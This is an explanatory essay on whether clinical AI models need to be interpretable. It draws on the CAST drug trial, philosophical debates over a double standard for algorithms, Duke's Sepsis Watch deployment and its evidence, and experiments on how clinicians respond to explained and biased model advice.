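The history of anaesthetics is similar. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* dates it from the successful use of ether in 1846. Around 1900 researchers proposed that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of cells. Researchers have since turned to ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave nerve cells, but which of these targets matter most remains unclear. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* finds that the many anaesthetics commonly assumed to work mainly through the receptor for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, bind to many different receptors. It argues that several of these probably contribute to unconsciousness.

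Researchers therefore know a good deal about what these drugs do in the body, but not which of the effects produce the benefit. Doctors could use the drugs without knowing this because they could observe what happened to patients. An anaesthetist can see within minutes whether the patient is unconscious, and can adjust the dose. Doctors rarely get such clear feedback on a sepsis model. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the patient was never going to develop it.

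### What the CAST trial found

The heart drugs in McCoy and colleagues' example included encainide and flecainide. They suppressed the extra beats that can follow a heart attack and sometimes turn into a chaotic, fatal rhythm. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely, believing they would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after one of the drugs had suppressed their extra beats. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

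In 1991 the investigators said they did not know why the drugs had increased deaths. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, give a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows electrical signals through the heart. Where the muscle is short of blood, the signals already travel unevenly, and slowing them further can allow a signal to circle back and trigger the muscle again. Most CAST patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore the heart's blood supply.

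Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the trial's result too broadly. Patients with stable heart disease and a heart that pumps well may not face the same danger, although the evidence is mostly observational and not yet strong enough to change practice. The original theory failed to predict the drugs' effects, but a better one may help doctors work out which patients the result applies to. Knowing a treatment's mechanism is therefore useful even after a large trial.

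Philosophers also disagree about what to conclude from CAST. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, explains that Howick uses the case to argue for relying on trials instead of reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that experts had never agreed about the treatment. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. According to Holman, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies organised a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had support from several companies and prevented critical discussion. The panel decided that a drug only had to suppress extra beats, and the agency agreed, so companies did not have to show that fewer patients died.

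If Holman is right, the early trials' use of the wrong outcome was a bigger problem than doctors' trust in a theory. That would make CAST an awkward example for anyone who defends a model by citing its accuracy. The drugs had performed well on the measure that regulators accepted. A sepsis model with a high AUROC has also performed well on an intermediate measure, but that does not show whether using the model saves lives.

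### Three different black boxes

People use the same phrase for three kinds of ignorance.

| Black box | What people cannot follow | How they learn what to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Why a disease or treatment has its effects | Trials and long experience with patients |
| The clinician's mind | How a doctor reached a judgement | Questioning the doctor and reviewing past decisions |
| The model | How a patient's data lead to an output | Tests, and inspection where the design allows it |

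An opaque model is no safer because the body is also poorly understood. A doctor with only a rough idea of how sepsis develops will find it harder to tell a mistaken alert from a correct one, and harder to judge an explanation of the alert. Both problems are reasons to test the model more thoroughly, as the Duke researchers concluded, but neither supports choosing a black box over a readable model.

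Another problem with the comparison with drugs is that the tests measure different things. A trial of lithium compares people who take it with people who don't, so it measures the effect of taking lithium. A test on past records measures only how well a model's predictions match what happened. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can do well on such a test and still cause harm. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of a certain group of patients will die even in intensive care, when the true figure is 60%. If doctors therefore withhold intensive care and 90% die, the prediction will look accurate, although 30 in every 100 patients died because doctors believed it.

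London recommends randomized trials of models, which would answer this objection, but the comparison with drugs is then fair only for models that have been tested in such a trial.

Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's data can shift. This is part of Grote's objection to treating trials of models like trials of drugs. Sendak and colleagues accept that hospitals need to watch for such changes. The difference is one of degree, because the patients who take a drug change too. Doctors now restore blood flow after a heart attack far more completely than they did at the time of CAST, which is one reason Karakasis and colleagues want to reconsider flecainide. But a hospital software update can change a model's inputs overnight.

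The most important difference between the body and a model is that people build models. Nobody chose to make the body hard to understand, and a doctor can't exchange it for a simpler one, but a developer who uses a neural network could have tried an additive model first. Doctors have to accept some ignorance about the body because nobody can avoid it, but that doesn't justify choosing a black box model. The developer needs another reason, such as evidence that the model is more accurate or helps patients more than an interpretable one.

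### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. London points out that they regularly have to judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect, often without good evidence from trials. It may be unclear what they based the judgement on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have agreed. If patients accept this from a doctor, it may seem unfair to expect more of a model.

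Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this complaint about decisions in general. People often give reasons after the event and are mistaken about what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues think these reasons are still useful, and draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by how a system is designed, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving to buy a house, people accept that explanation without a description of her neurons.

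Zerilli and colleagues want software to offer similar explanations, such as which factors most influenced a decision. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they object when officials demand a view of a machine's inner workings that no human decision-maker could give of their own. Their main example is a British House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be able to explain its decisions fully. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such rules would keep deep learning out of the fields that could benefit most.

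The double standard may have a psychological cause. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that a double standard can be justified. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. One sensor sent the plane's stabilising software a false reading of its angle, and the software pushed the nose down. Someone could explain this by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, but an engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design depended on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also hold people more responsible for what software does, because people can inspect and change software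 much more easily than a brain. They conclude that a higher standard for software should be the default, though other considerations could override it.

They also doubt that every neural network can meet even the human standard. A network that detects dogs in pictures might rely on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³, where each *x* is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. Software could offer a simpler description, but nobody could be sure it was faithful.

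The crash is good evidence that investigators need to know how developers designed a system, what data it receives and what happens when the data are wrong. A hospital can demand all of this information about a neural network. The crash is weaker evidence that doctors need an explanation of each prediction.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if AI is no more opaque than people are, human minds are opaque in a stable and familiar way because they evolved slowly and work much alike, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly. He mentions the fear that an AI system could carry out its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, and the more ordinary worry that AI will create new and better hidden forms of discrimination. A medical example might be the network that responded to the word "portable" on chest X-rays, a mistake that colleagues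 would hardly expect a radiologist to make.

Doctors disagree more than Hill's argument suggests, at least about sepsis, since specialists who read the same written case came to opposite conclusions. A hospital can also test a model on thousands of past cases before using it, which it can't do with a new doctor. London counts this as an advantage of algorithms. But many hospitals may use the same faulty model, so its mistakes can affect far more patients than one doctor's. That justifies stricter checks on models than on individual doctors, but the checks could be tests instead of explanations.

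### When treatment depends on the cause

The Duke team's reasoning also depends on how sepsis is treated. Elish notes that the treatment is not "path dependent", meaning that doctors give the same treatment however the sepsis developed. The right treatment for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, does depend on the cause. For example, a blocked artery needs reopening, while a torn valve needs surgery.

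Sendak and colleagues say they did not prioritize explainability because regulations promote a standard treatment for sepsis, regardless of its cause. An unexplained alert may be enough if the doctor would respond the same way whatever triggered it. With cardiogenic shock, the doctor would still have to find the cause before treating it properly.

An explanation of the alert wouldn't necessarily tell the doctor the underlying cause. It might show that low blood pressure and a fast pulse had raised the score, but these are common in many kinds of shock. She needs to know what is wrong with the heart, and a model trained only to predict shock may not contain that information, however interpretable it is. The example shows that doctors sometimes need to understand the illness, which is different from understanding the model.

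### How settled sepsis treatment is

The standard treatment at Duke followed SEP-1, a set of measures that the US Medicare agency introduced in 2015. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* lists the main ones. Doctors should give broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of recognising possible sepsis, take blood cultures, measure lactate and give fluids rapidly. If blood pressure stays low, they should add drugs to raise it. At first hospitals only had to report how often they complied, but in 2023 the agency announced that it would start rewarding them for complying.

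Sendak and colleagues wrote that research had shown these guidelines to improve patients' outcomes. More recent studies make this less certain. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025), Rhee, Train and colleagues reviewed the records of 590 adults with sepsis in the emergency departments of four academic hospitals. Of the 335 whose care complied with SEP-1, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the other 255.

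However, the patients whose care did not comply tended to be older, and 42% of them had septic shock, compared with 32% of the others. They were also harder to diagnose, since 53% had no fever, compared with 36%. The researchers adjusted for more and more of these differences. In their results, an odds ratio below 1 means that patients whose care complied had lower odds of dying.

| Differences taken into account | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
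|---|---|---|
| Demographics and other long-term illnesses | 0.71 | 0.42–1.18 |
| Also the source of the infection | 0.71 | 0.43–1.20 |
| Also the severity of the illness | 0.86 | 0.50–1.49 |
| Also signs of a complicated case | 1.08 | 0.61–1.91 |

After the last adjustment, the apparent benefit of SEP-1 disappeared. The confidence interval is wide, so compliance could still cut the odds of death by more than a third or nearly double them. CIDRAP also reports that a review of earlier studies, published a month before, found no evidence that compliance lowers mortality.

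Both studies cast doubt on the value of requiring the same set of measures for everyone with sepsis, but neither shows that antibiotics don't help these patients. The Infectious Diseases Society of America wants Medicare to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by their patients' outcomes, which would give doctors more freedom to adapt treatment.

If doctors should adapt the treatment, the Duke team had less reason to set explanations aside. In Rhee, Train and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the patients came to hospital mainly for something other than an infection. An unexplained alert and a standard list of steps won't much help a doctor decide how much fluid is safe for a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure.

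SEP-1 also raises the problem that Holman saw in the trials before CAST, because completing its steps more often, like suppressing extra heartbeats, is worthwhile only if patients do better as a result. The Duke team aimed to improve sepsis care as Medicare measured it, and Elish reports that reducing deaths was not necessarily part of the goal.

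## Sepsis Watch: how one hospital put an unexplained model to work

Duke University Hospital was performing poorly on Medicare's measure of sepsis treatment when some of its clinicians proposed the Sepsis Watch project in October 2015. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports on 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018, a few months before the system went live. Staff took blood cultures from 90% of them within three hours, but gave only 62% antibiotics in that time. About half (51%) received antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test on time, and nearly 9% died in hospital.

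An earlier warning system had not helped. It sent pop-up messages to the staff treating each patient, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients. Sendak and colleagues report that staff cancelled 86% of them. Clinicians thought that most failures happened after someone had recognised sepsis, because staff began treatment but missed the later steps. The team therefore built a model to predict sepsis and an application to track whether each patient's treatment was complete. Better tracking could improve care even if the predictions added little.

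### How the model scores a patient

The model, described in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), estimates every hour the probability that a patient will meet the team's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. The definition requires at least two SIRS points, an order for a blood culture and at least one sign of organ failure. The model uses 86 variables, including age, past illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines.

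Staff measure these things at irregular times, but the neural network needs a value for every hour. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve from scattered points, fills the gaps. If a nurse records a pulse of 100 at 1 p.m. and 120 at 5 p.m., the process might estimate 110 for 3 p.m., with a wide range of plausible values. The range for 1:15 p.m. would be much narrower, because the pulse is unlikely to have changed much in 15 minutes. Duke's version estimates all the curves together and learns how they are related, so a falling blood pressure might raise its estimate of an untested lactate level.

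A recurrent neural network then reads the hours in order. At hour *t* it combines the new values, *x*ₜ, with a list of numbers, *h*ₜ₋₁, that summarises the hours before:

*h*ₜ = F(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

riskₜ = G(*h*ₜ)

Training sets the weights inside F and G. Because the network carries *h* forward, it can treat a lactate of 3 that has risen from 1 differently from a lactate of 3 that has fallen from 5. But the numbers in *h* have no medical names, and each may depend on every input so far. A doctor looking at them could not tell why the risk had risen from 0.40 to 0.64.

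The team developed the model on 42,979 admissions from 2014 and 2015, and 19% of those patients developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.88 on the tenth of admissions that the team had kept back for the final test, and 0.94 on 39,786 emergency department visits in 2018. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that the AUROC rose because the mix of patients changed. The later data included people who went home without being admitted, and only 6% of the visits led to sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so adding many low-risk patients raises the AUROC without making the model better at the difficult cases.

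### What the neural network added

Bedoya and colleagues also compared the model with simpler methods. They allowed each method an average of three alerts an hour and counted how many of the hospital's 17.9 daily sepsis cases it caught early.

| Method | AUROC | Cases caught early per day |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with Gaussian process | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 10.1 |
| Cox regression | 0.85 | 9.5 |
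| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 8.0 |
| SIRS | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| National Early Warning Score | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| qSOFA, a short bedside version of SOFA | 0.48 | 2.2 |

At this setting, the neural network typically gave five hours' warning, but two hours or less in a quarter of cases. It raised three alerts an hour, or 72 a day, and about 15% of them were right.

Cox regression is a linear model of how soon an event will happen, and a person can read its weights. It caught one fewer case a day than the neural network. That difference matters if early treatment would have saved the patient, but it is small compared with the gap between either method and the bedside scores. The team did not test an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, so another readable model might have come closer to the neural network.

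The version Duke launched also lacked the Gaussian process. Sendak reports that removing it saved engineering work and barely reduced performance. Yet Bedoya and colleagues thought the Gaussian process was probably why their model beat the others. Either it mattered less than they believed, or the launched version had a smaller advantage over the readable models than the table suggests.

Sendak says that the hospital's clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. The standard treatment for sepsis also made explanations seem less necessary. Sendak and colleagues add that users could not follow the whole network or use the available explanation methods to reliably understand how its inputs affected its output. Bedoya and colleagues published a general ranking of the most important inputs, with a warning that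 these need not be causes of sepsis, but the team did not try to explain individual alerts.

### From a red card to a decision

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man comes to the emergency department with a cough, and two hours later the model puts his risk of sepsis at 0.64. The application shows each patient as a coloured card, and his turns red because his risk is above 0.60. Patients at lower risk have orange or yellow cards. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the definition of sepsis and turns their cards black.

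A rapid response nurse sees the red card on her tablet. She may be in another part of the hospital and has never met the man. She reads his history, test results, medicines and the emergency staff's notes in his medical record, then telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) quotes one nurse's description of her usual call. She tells the doctor that the patient has come up as high risk, mentions his cough and the tests and treatment already under way, and asks whether the doctor is considering sepsis.

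The physician decides, and the nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. If the physician rules out sepsis, the nurse moves the man's card to a list of screened patients. If he needs treatment, she moves the card to another list and checks over the next six hours that he receives each step. When a doctor has ordered antibiotics but nobody has given them, she calls the patient's bedside nurse.

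In the team's tests, 20% of alerts at the red threshold were correct. On average, then, one in five calls about red cards would concern a patient who goes on to meet the definition of sepsis. If each alert has an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that a physician takes five calls and sees no cases of sepsis is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A false alert takes a few minutes of the nurse's time and interrupts the physician, but it leads to needless antibiotics only if the physician decides to treat. That makes a low positive predictive value easier to accept than it would be if the model ordered the treatment. The team also agreed that one nurse should receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, to keep the number manageable.

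In tests before launch, the system identified about seven patients a day as high risk for sepsis and about 14 who already met the definition of it. So the neural network was responsible for only about a third of the patients who would prompt a call. A fixed rule found the rest, and anyone could explain those alerts by listing the criteria the patient had met.

### What the team offered in place of explanations

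Staff still needed some reason to take the red cards seriously. The team relied on several safeguards.

| Safeguard | What Duke did |
|---|---|
| Local validation | Trained and tested the model on Duke's own patients, and compared it with other methods |
| Silent period | Ran the system on live data for three months before nurses began acting on it |
| "Model Facts" sheet | Gave staff a page on the model's purpose, test results and limits |
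| Governance committee | Brought nurses, physicians and managers together each month to review progress and complaints |
| Safety board | Asked senior researchers and the chief nursing officer to oversee safety and effectiveness |
| Registered study | Named the outcomes in advance and set targets for improvement |

During the silent period the team corrected differences between the live data and the stored records. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases, three days after each alert, to check the threshold. A project leader told Elish that this testing showed only that the model could predict a first episode of sepsis at Duke University Hospital, before transfer to intensive care. The team would have to test it again before using it at another hospital or on other wards.

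The "Model Facts" sheet resembles the label on a medicine. The team used it to tell staff that the model was not interpretable and gave no reasons for a high score, and that they should weigh the score alongside everything else they knew. The team also warned them not to use the model as a diagnosis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and advised them to stop using it if its performance deteriorated or clinicians raised concerns. A nurse could not learn from the sheet why the man with the cough had a red card, but she could learn whether the developers had tested the model on patients like hers, which is the kind of information Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor needs.

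The team adapted its evidence to its audience. Managers wanted statistics. Nurses and doctors were more interested in individual cases, so the team showed them examples in which the model had detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. The team presented the model's failures as well as its successes, but it avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications. A physician told Elish that "machine learning" had negative connotations among doctors. Avoiding such terms may have helped staff accept the system, but it can't have helped them understand it. Both nurses and physicians later told Sandhu that they didn't know enough to judge whether the model was valid.

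Some of the safeguards also let people intervene. While setting the targets, the clinical team openly discussed turning the system off if care did not improve. The developers normally handed a project over after a year, but they continued to maintain this one and displayed the model's activity on a large screen in their office. The governance committee approved changes that nurses suggested, such as letting them write longer comments about a patient.

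Sendak estimates that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who worked on it. A hospital that bought only the software would get none of the local testing or the relationships that Duke relied on. The safeguards gave staff good reasons to trust the system in general, but only one in five alerts was right, and when a physician received one, the nurse still had to look at the patient's record to find out whether it was correct.

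### The nurses' repair work

Elish, who had independent funding, continued her fieldwork after the launch. In all, her fieldwork included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation in the hospital. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published a fuller account, *Repairing Innovation*, in 2020 through the research institute Data & Society. PS News (2023) describes the work as a two-year study.

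Elish and Watkins argue that a new technology disrupts the routines and relationships around it, and that somebody has to repair them before the technology can work. According to Data & Society, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work at Duke, and hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work.

The largest disruption was to the hierarchy. Attending physicians normally decide which patients need evaluating, but now a nurse was phoning them to suggest a diagnosis for a patient they had seen and she had not. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, reports that this caused tension at first. The two groups had had little contact before, and one nurse told Sandhu that it was hard to press for antibiotics when the doctors didn't know who she was.

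The nurses found their own ways to make the calls acceptable. Many waited until after a shift change, or held off so that they could discuss several patients from the same part of the department in one call. Some began by asking whether it was a good time to talk. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a summary of a talk by Elish and two members of Duke's staff, adds that nurses judged physicians' moods by asking how they were. Elish and Watkins call this emotional labour, meaning that the nurses had to manage other people's feelings to get their work done.

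The design team had planned for nurses to make calls but not for most of this. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article about the Duke project, Elish says she expects projects to fail if hospitals put resources only into the technology. The evidence from Duke gives her at least some support. The same model would probably have fared no better than the earlier system if it had sent pop-up messages directly to physicians. Physicians told Sandhu that they tended to ignore pop-ups but paid attention when a person called.

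However, the repairs delayed some calls, which were held until a shift change ended or until there was a second patient to discuss. The calls still irritated some physicians. One complained that every call disrupted the department's work, often without providing any new information.

### Why nurses trusted the system more than physicians did

Sandhu interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019, for about 35 minutes each. The nurses were much more positive than the physicians. They thought Sepsis Watch was more accurate than the warning score they had used before, and one nurse recalled patients who had appeared on the tablet and later arrived in her intensive care unit. The physicians complained of false alarms, for instance about patients whose chronic lung disease had flared up. One physician remembered at least two patients who had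 gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

The nurses and physicians had seen different evidence. A nurse with the tablet could watch every patient in the department, and the project team gave the nurses data on how well the programme was working. A physician knew mainly about her own patients, and most of the red cards she heard about would have been false alarms. Several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the system had caught. Without that feedback, a physician could reasonably conclude from her own experience that the model was poor, even if it was performing as expected from the tests.

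The difference may also reflect who took part. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven physicians. Sandhu acknowledges that including these four may have made the findings more favourable. With so few interviews, their views could explain much of the gap.

Physicians also doubted that their department needed help. They told Sandhu that emergency doctors at a large teaching hospital think about sepsis all the time, and that the system would be more useful to trainees or in hospitals with fewer resources. Royer gives a different account, in which managers saw the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis but its physicians did not consider sepsis a priority. Care could probably have been better either way, since by Duke's own figures only about half of the patients had received the three basic steps on time. But a physician who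 recognises sepsis promptly may need a prediction less than she needs someone to check that the antibiotics arrive.

### The physician who suspected the blood cultures

One physician thought he had worked out what the model was doing. He told Sandhu that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. By then he had already considered an infection and decided that he wasn't worried enough to begin the full treatment for sepsis.

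He had good reason to be suspicious. The team's definition of sepsis includes an order for a blood culture, so if a patient already has two SIRS points and failing kidneys, the order is enough to turn the card black at the next check. The model's inputs also include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, because the team had found that recording these actions improved its predictions. To some extent, then, the model predicts that a doctor is about to suspect an infection. Such an alert may remind her to finish the treatment, but she learns little about the patient from it.

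The physician could have learned most of this from a plain description of the sepsis definition and the model's inputs, without an explanation of the neural network. The definition also affects the test results. If a patient has sepsis but no doctor orders a blood culture, the records will show no sepsis, and a correct alert will count as a false alarm. A warning would be most valuable for patients whom doctors overlook completely, but the tests could not count those warnings as correct.

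Nurses told Sandhu that in the early weeks some other physicians asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They feared being sued for ignoring the warning if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. A physician who overrules an unexplained alert can't justify her decision by pointing to a mistake in the model's reasoning, but she can record her own reasons for thinking that the patient does not have sepsis. According to Sandhu, nurses and physicians worked together better as time went on.

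### Who supplied the reasons

Sendak and colleagues concluded from the project that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs don't. At Duke, nurses did much of the work of connecting the model's outputs to clinical decisions. They started reading a patient's record before calling the physician, which one nurse called "due diligence", because they expected questions. The designers had not asked them to do this.

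For the man with the cough, the nurse might report that his pulse is fast, that he takes steroids and that nobody has measured his lactate. The physician can check each of these facts and decide whether together they justify treatment, though they may not be what led the model to estimate his risk at 0.64. This roughly fits Hatherley and colleagues' argument that a justification can be good without being the real cause of a conclusion. The nurse's reasons are also less likely to mislead than a post hoc explanation on a screen, as long as the physician understands that they come from her and not the model.

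Her review is only partly independent, because she has already seen the red card and may look for evidence that supports it. Many sick people have a fast pulse or an abnormal blood test, so she will often find something. If she finds nothing worrying in the record, she can only tell the physician that the card is red.

This was a particular problem early in a patient's visit, when the record was nearly empty. Nurses told Sandhu that they felt uncomfortable calling with so little information and often waited for more. A prediction is most valuable before the signs are obvious, but that is also when the nurse has the fewest reasons to offer. Waiting two hours uses up much of the typical five-hour warning. One nurse was frustrated that physicians would not treat patients who looked stable, when the purpose was to act before they became unstable. The physicians' caution was also reasonable, since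 most patients with a red card would never develop sepsis.

Physicians did sometimes ask for the model's reasons. A nurse told Sandhu that physicians would ask her why a patient was high risk when he didn't look septic, and that she didn't know. Some physicians said they needed to know how and why the model had reached its prediction. Duke's experience shows that a hospital can run an unexplained model in routine care, but not that explanations would have been useless. The team never gave physicians a version with explanations, so we don't know whether they would have trusted the model more or whether their trust would have been better justified.

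There is little evidence about over-reliance. Sendak and colleagues say staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted, but they don't report how often anyone followed a wrong alert. The interviews contain more signs of under-reliance. One nurse said she never argued with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and she had not. Her deference protects patients from false alarms but also makes it easy for a physician to dismiss a correct alert. Even so, physicians who distrusted an alert told Sandhu that they sometimes watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

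### Whether patients did better

The team registered its study of Sepsis Watch at ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT03655626). The main outcome is how often patients receive the recommended steps of sepsis treatment. Secondary outcomes are deaths, admissions to intensive care and length of stay. The team also planned to check for overtreatment, since early antibiotics do not necessarily help.

The study compares patients before and after the launch. Sendak explains that the team considered assigning patients at random but expected clinicians to struggle if they used the system for only some patients. The trained nurses might also have applied what they had learned to all patients. These are real difficulties, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the model from everything else that changed. Medicare had begun to monitor sepsis treatment, the nurses had new training, and physicians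 were getting regular calls about sepsis. One physician told Sandhu that he imagined the Sepsis Watch team watching him and waited for their call. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the reminders had improved care more than the model's alerts had.

A trial could test this by having nurses at some hospitals call about patients the model flagged, and nurses at others call about patients chosen by a simple rule such as SIRS. Sendak suggests a later trial that would randomly assign whole sites to use Sepsis Watch or not, which would at least measure the effect of the complete system.

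Duke does not appear to have published the results of the registered study. The team stated on the "Model Facts" sheet that the system had improved compliance with sepsis treatment, but gave no figures. Royer reports that hospital managers thought Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), a review, also credits the system with better compliance, but the percentages it cites are ones Duke recorded before the launch, so they are not evidence of improvement. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a study from another hospital system, reported fewer deaths after the launch of a different model, though it too relied on a comparison over time.

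Later data from Duke will also be hard to interpret. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records, so a system that prevents sepsis could appear to become less accurate. Retraining the model on those records might cause it to rate such patients as low risk, much as the pneumonia models predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Sendak acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future research.

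Most of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the system. Eleven of the people who wrote Sendak's study are named as inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to Cohere Med in 2019, although none of them owned shares in the company. Several inventors also worked on Sandhu's study, and managers invited the staff who took part in it. That gives readers some reason to discount the praise. The complaints about false alarms, interruptions and missed patients are more convincing because the people who published them had little to gain.

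The best evidence from outside Duke concerns accuracy. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the model on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.177 to 0.252. The model still ranked patients well at a different kind of hospital, but most of its alerts would have been false. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), lists three employees of Cohere Med among its authors.

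Valan and colleagues used stored records from 2020 and 2021, so their results can't show what nurses and physicians at Summa would do with the alerts. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) reports on the practical difficulties at Summa. Live data can differ greatly from stored records, and a community health system without large resources will struggle to prove that early alerts change doctors' decisions or speed up antibiotics. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019, but it is unclear whether any Duke hospital still uses it in 2026.

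## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Duke never tried a version of Sepsis Watch with explanations, but other researchers have run experiments in which they showed clinicians a model's advice with or without an explanation and compared their decisions. The researchers usually know the correct diagnosis, and some also choose when the advice will be wrong, so they can measure over-reliance directly.

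### Heat maps and a biased model

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help doctors catch a model's systematic errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

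Each clinician assessed two patients without a model, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

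Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy with each kind of help, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, which suggests that the heat maps prevented only about a fifth of the harm. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

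The fault was visible to these clinicians in the explanation, because the map highlighted bones and pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Some may have treated the coloured patches as decoration, or assumed that the model had found something they could not see. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result for a psychiatric prescribing tool, whose explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

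Wrong advice can mislead even experienced specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

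### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers who say that explanations "help" may be referring to any of four outcomes:

- stated trust, which is what clinicians report about the system;
- agreement, which is how often their decisions match its advice;
- accuracy when the advice is right;
- accuracy when the advice is wrong.

If an explanation simply made doctors more willing to follow advice, it would raise the first three and lower the last.

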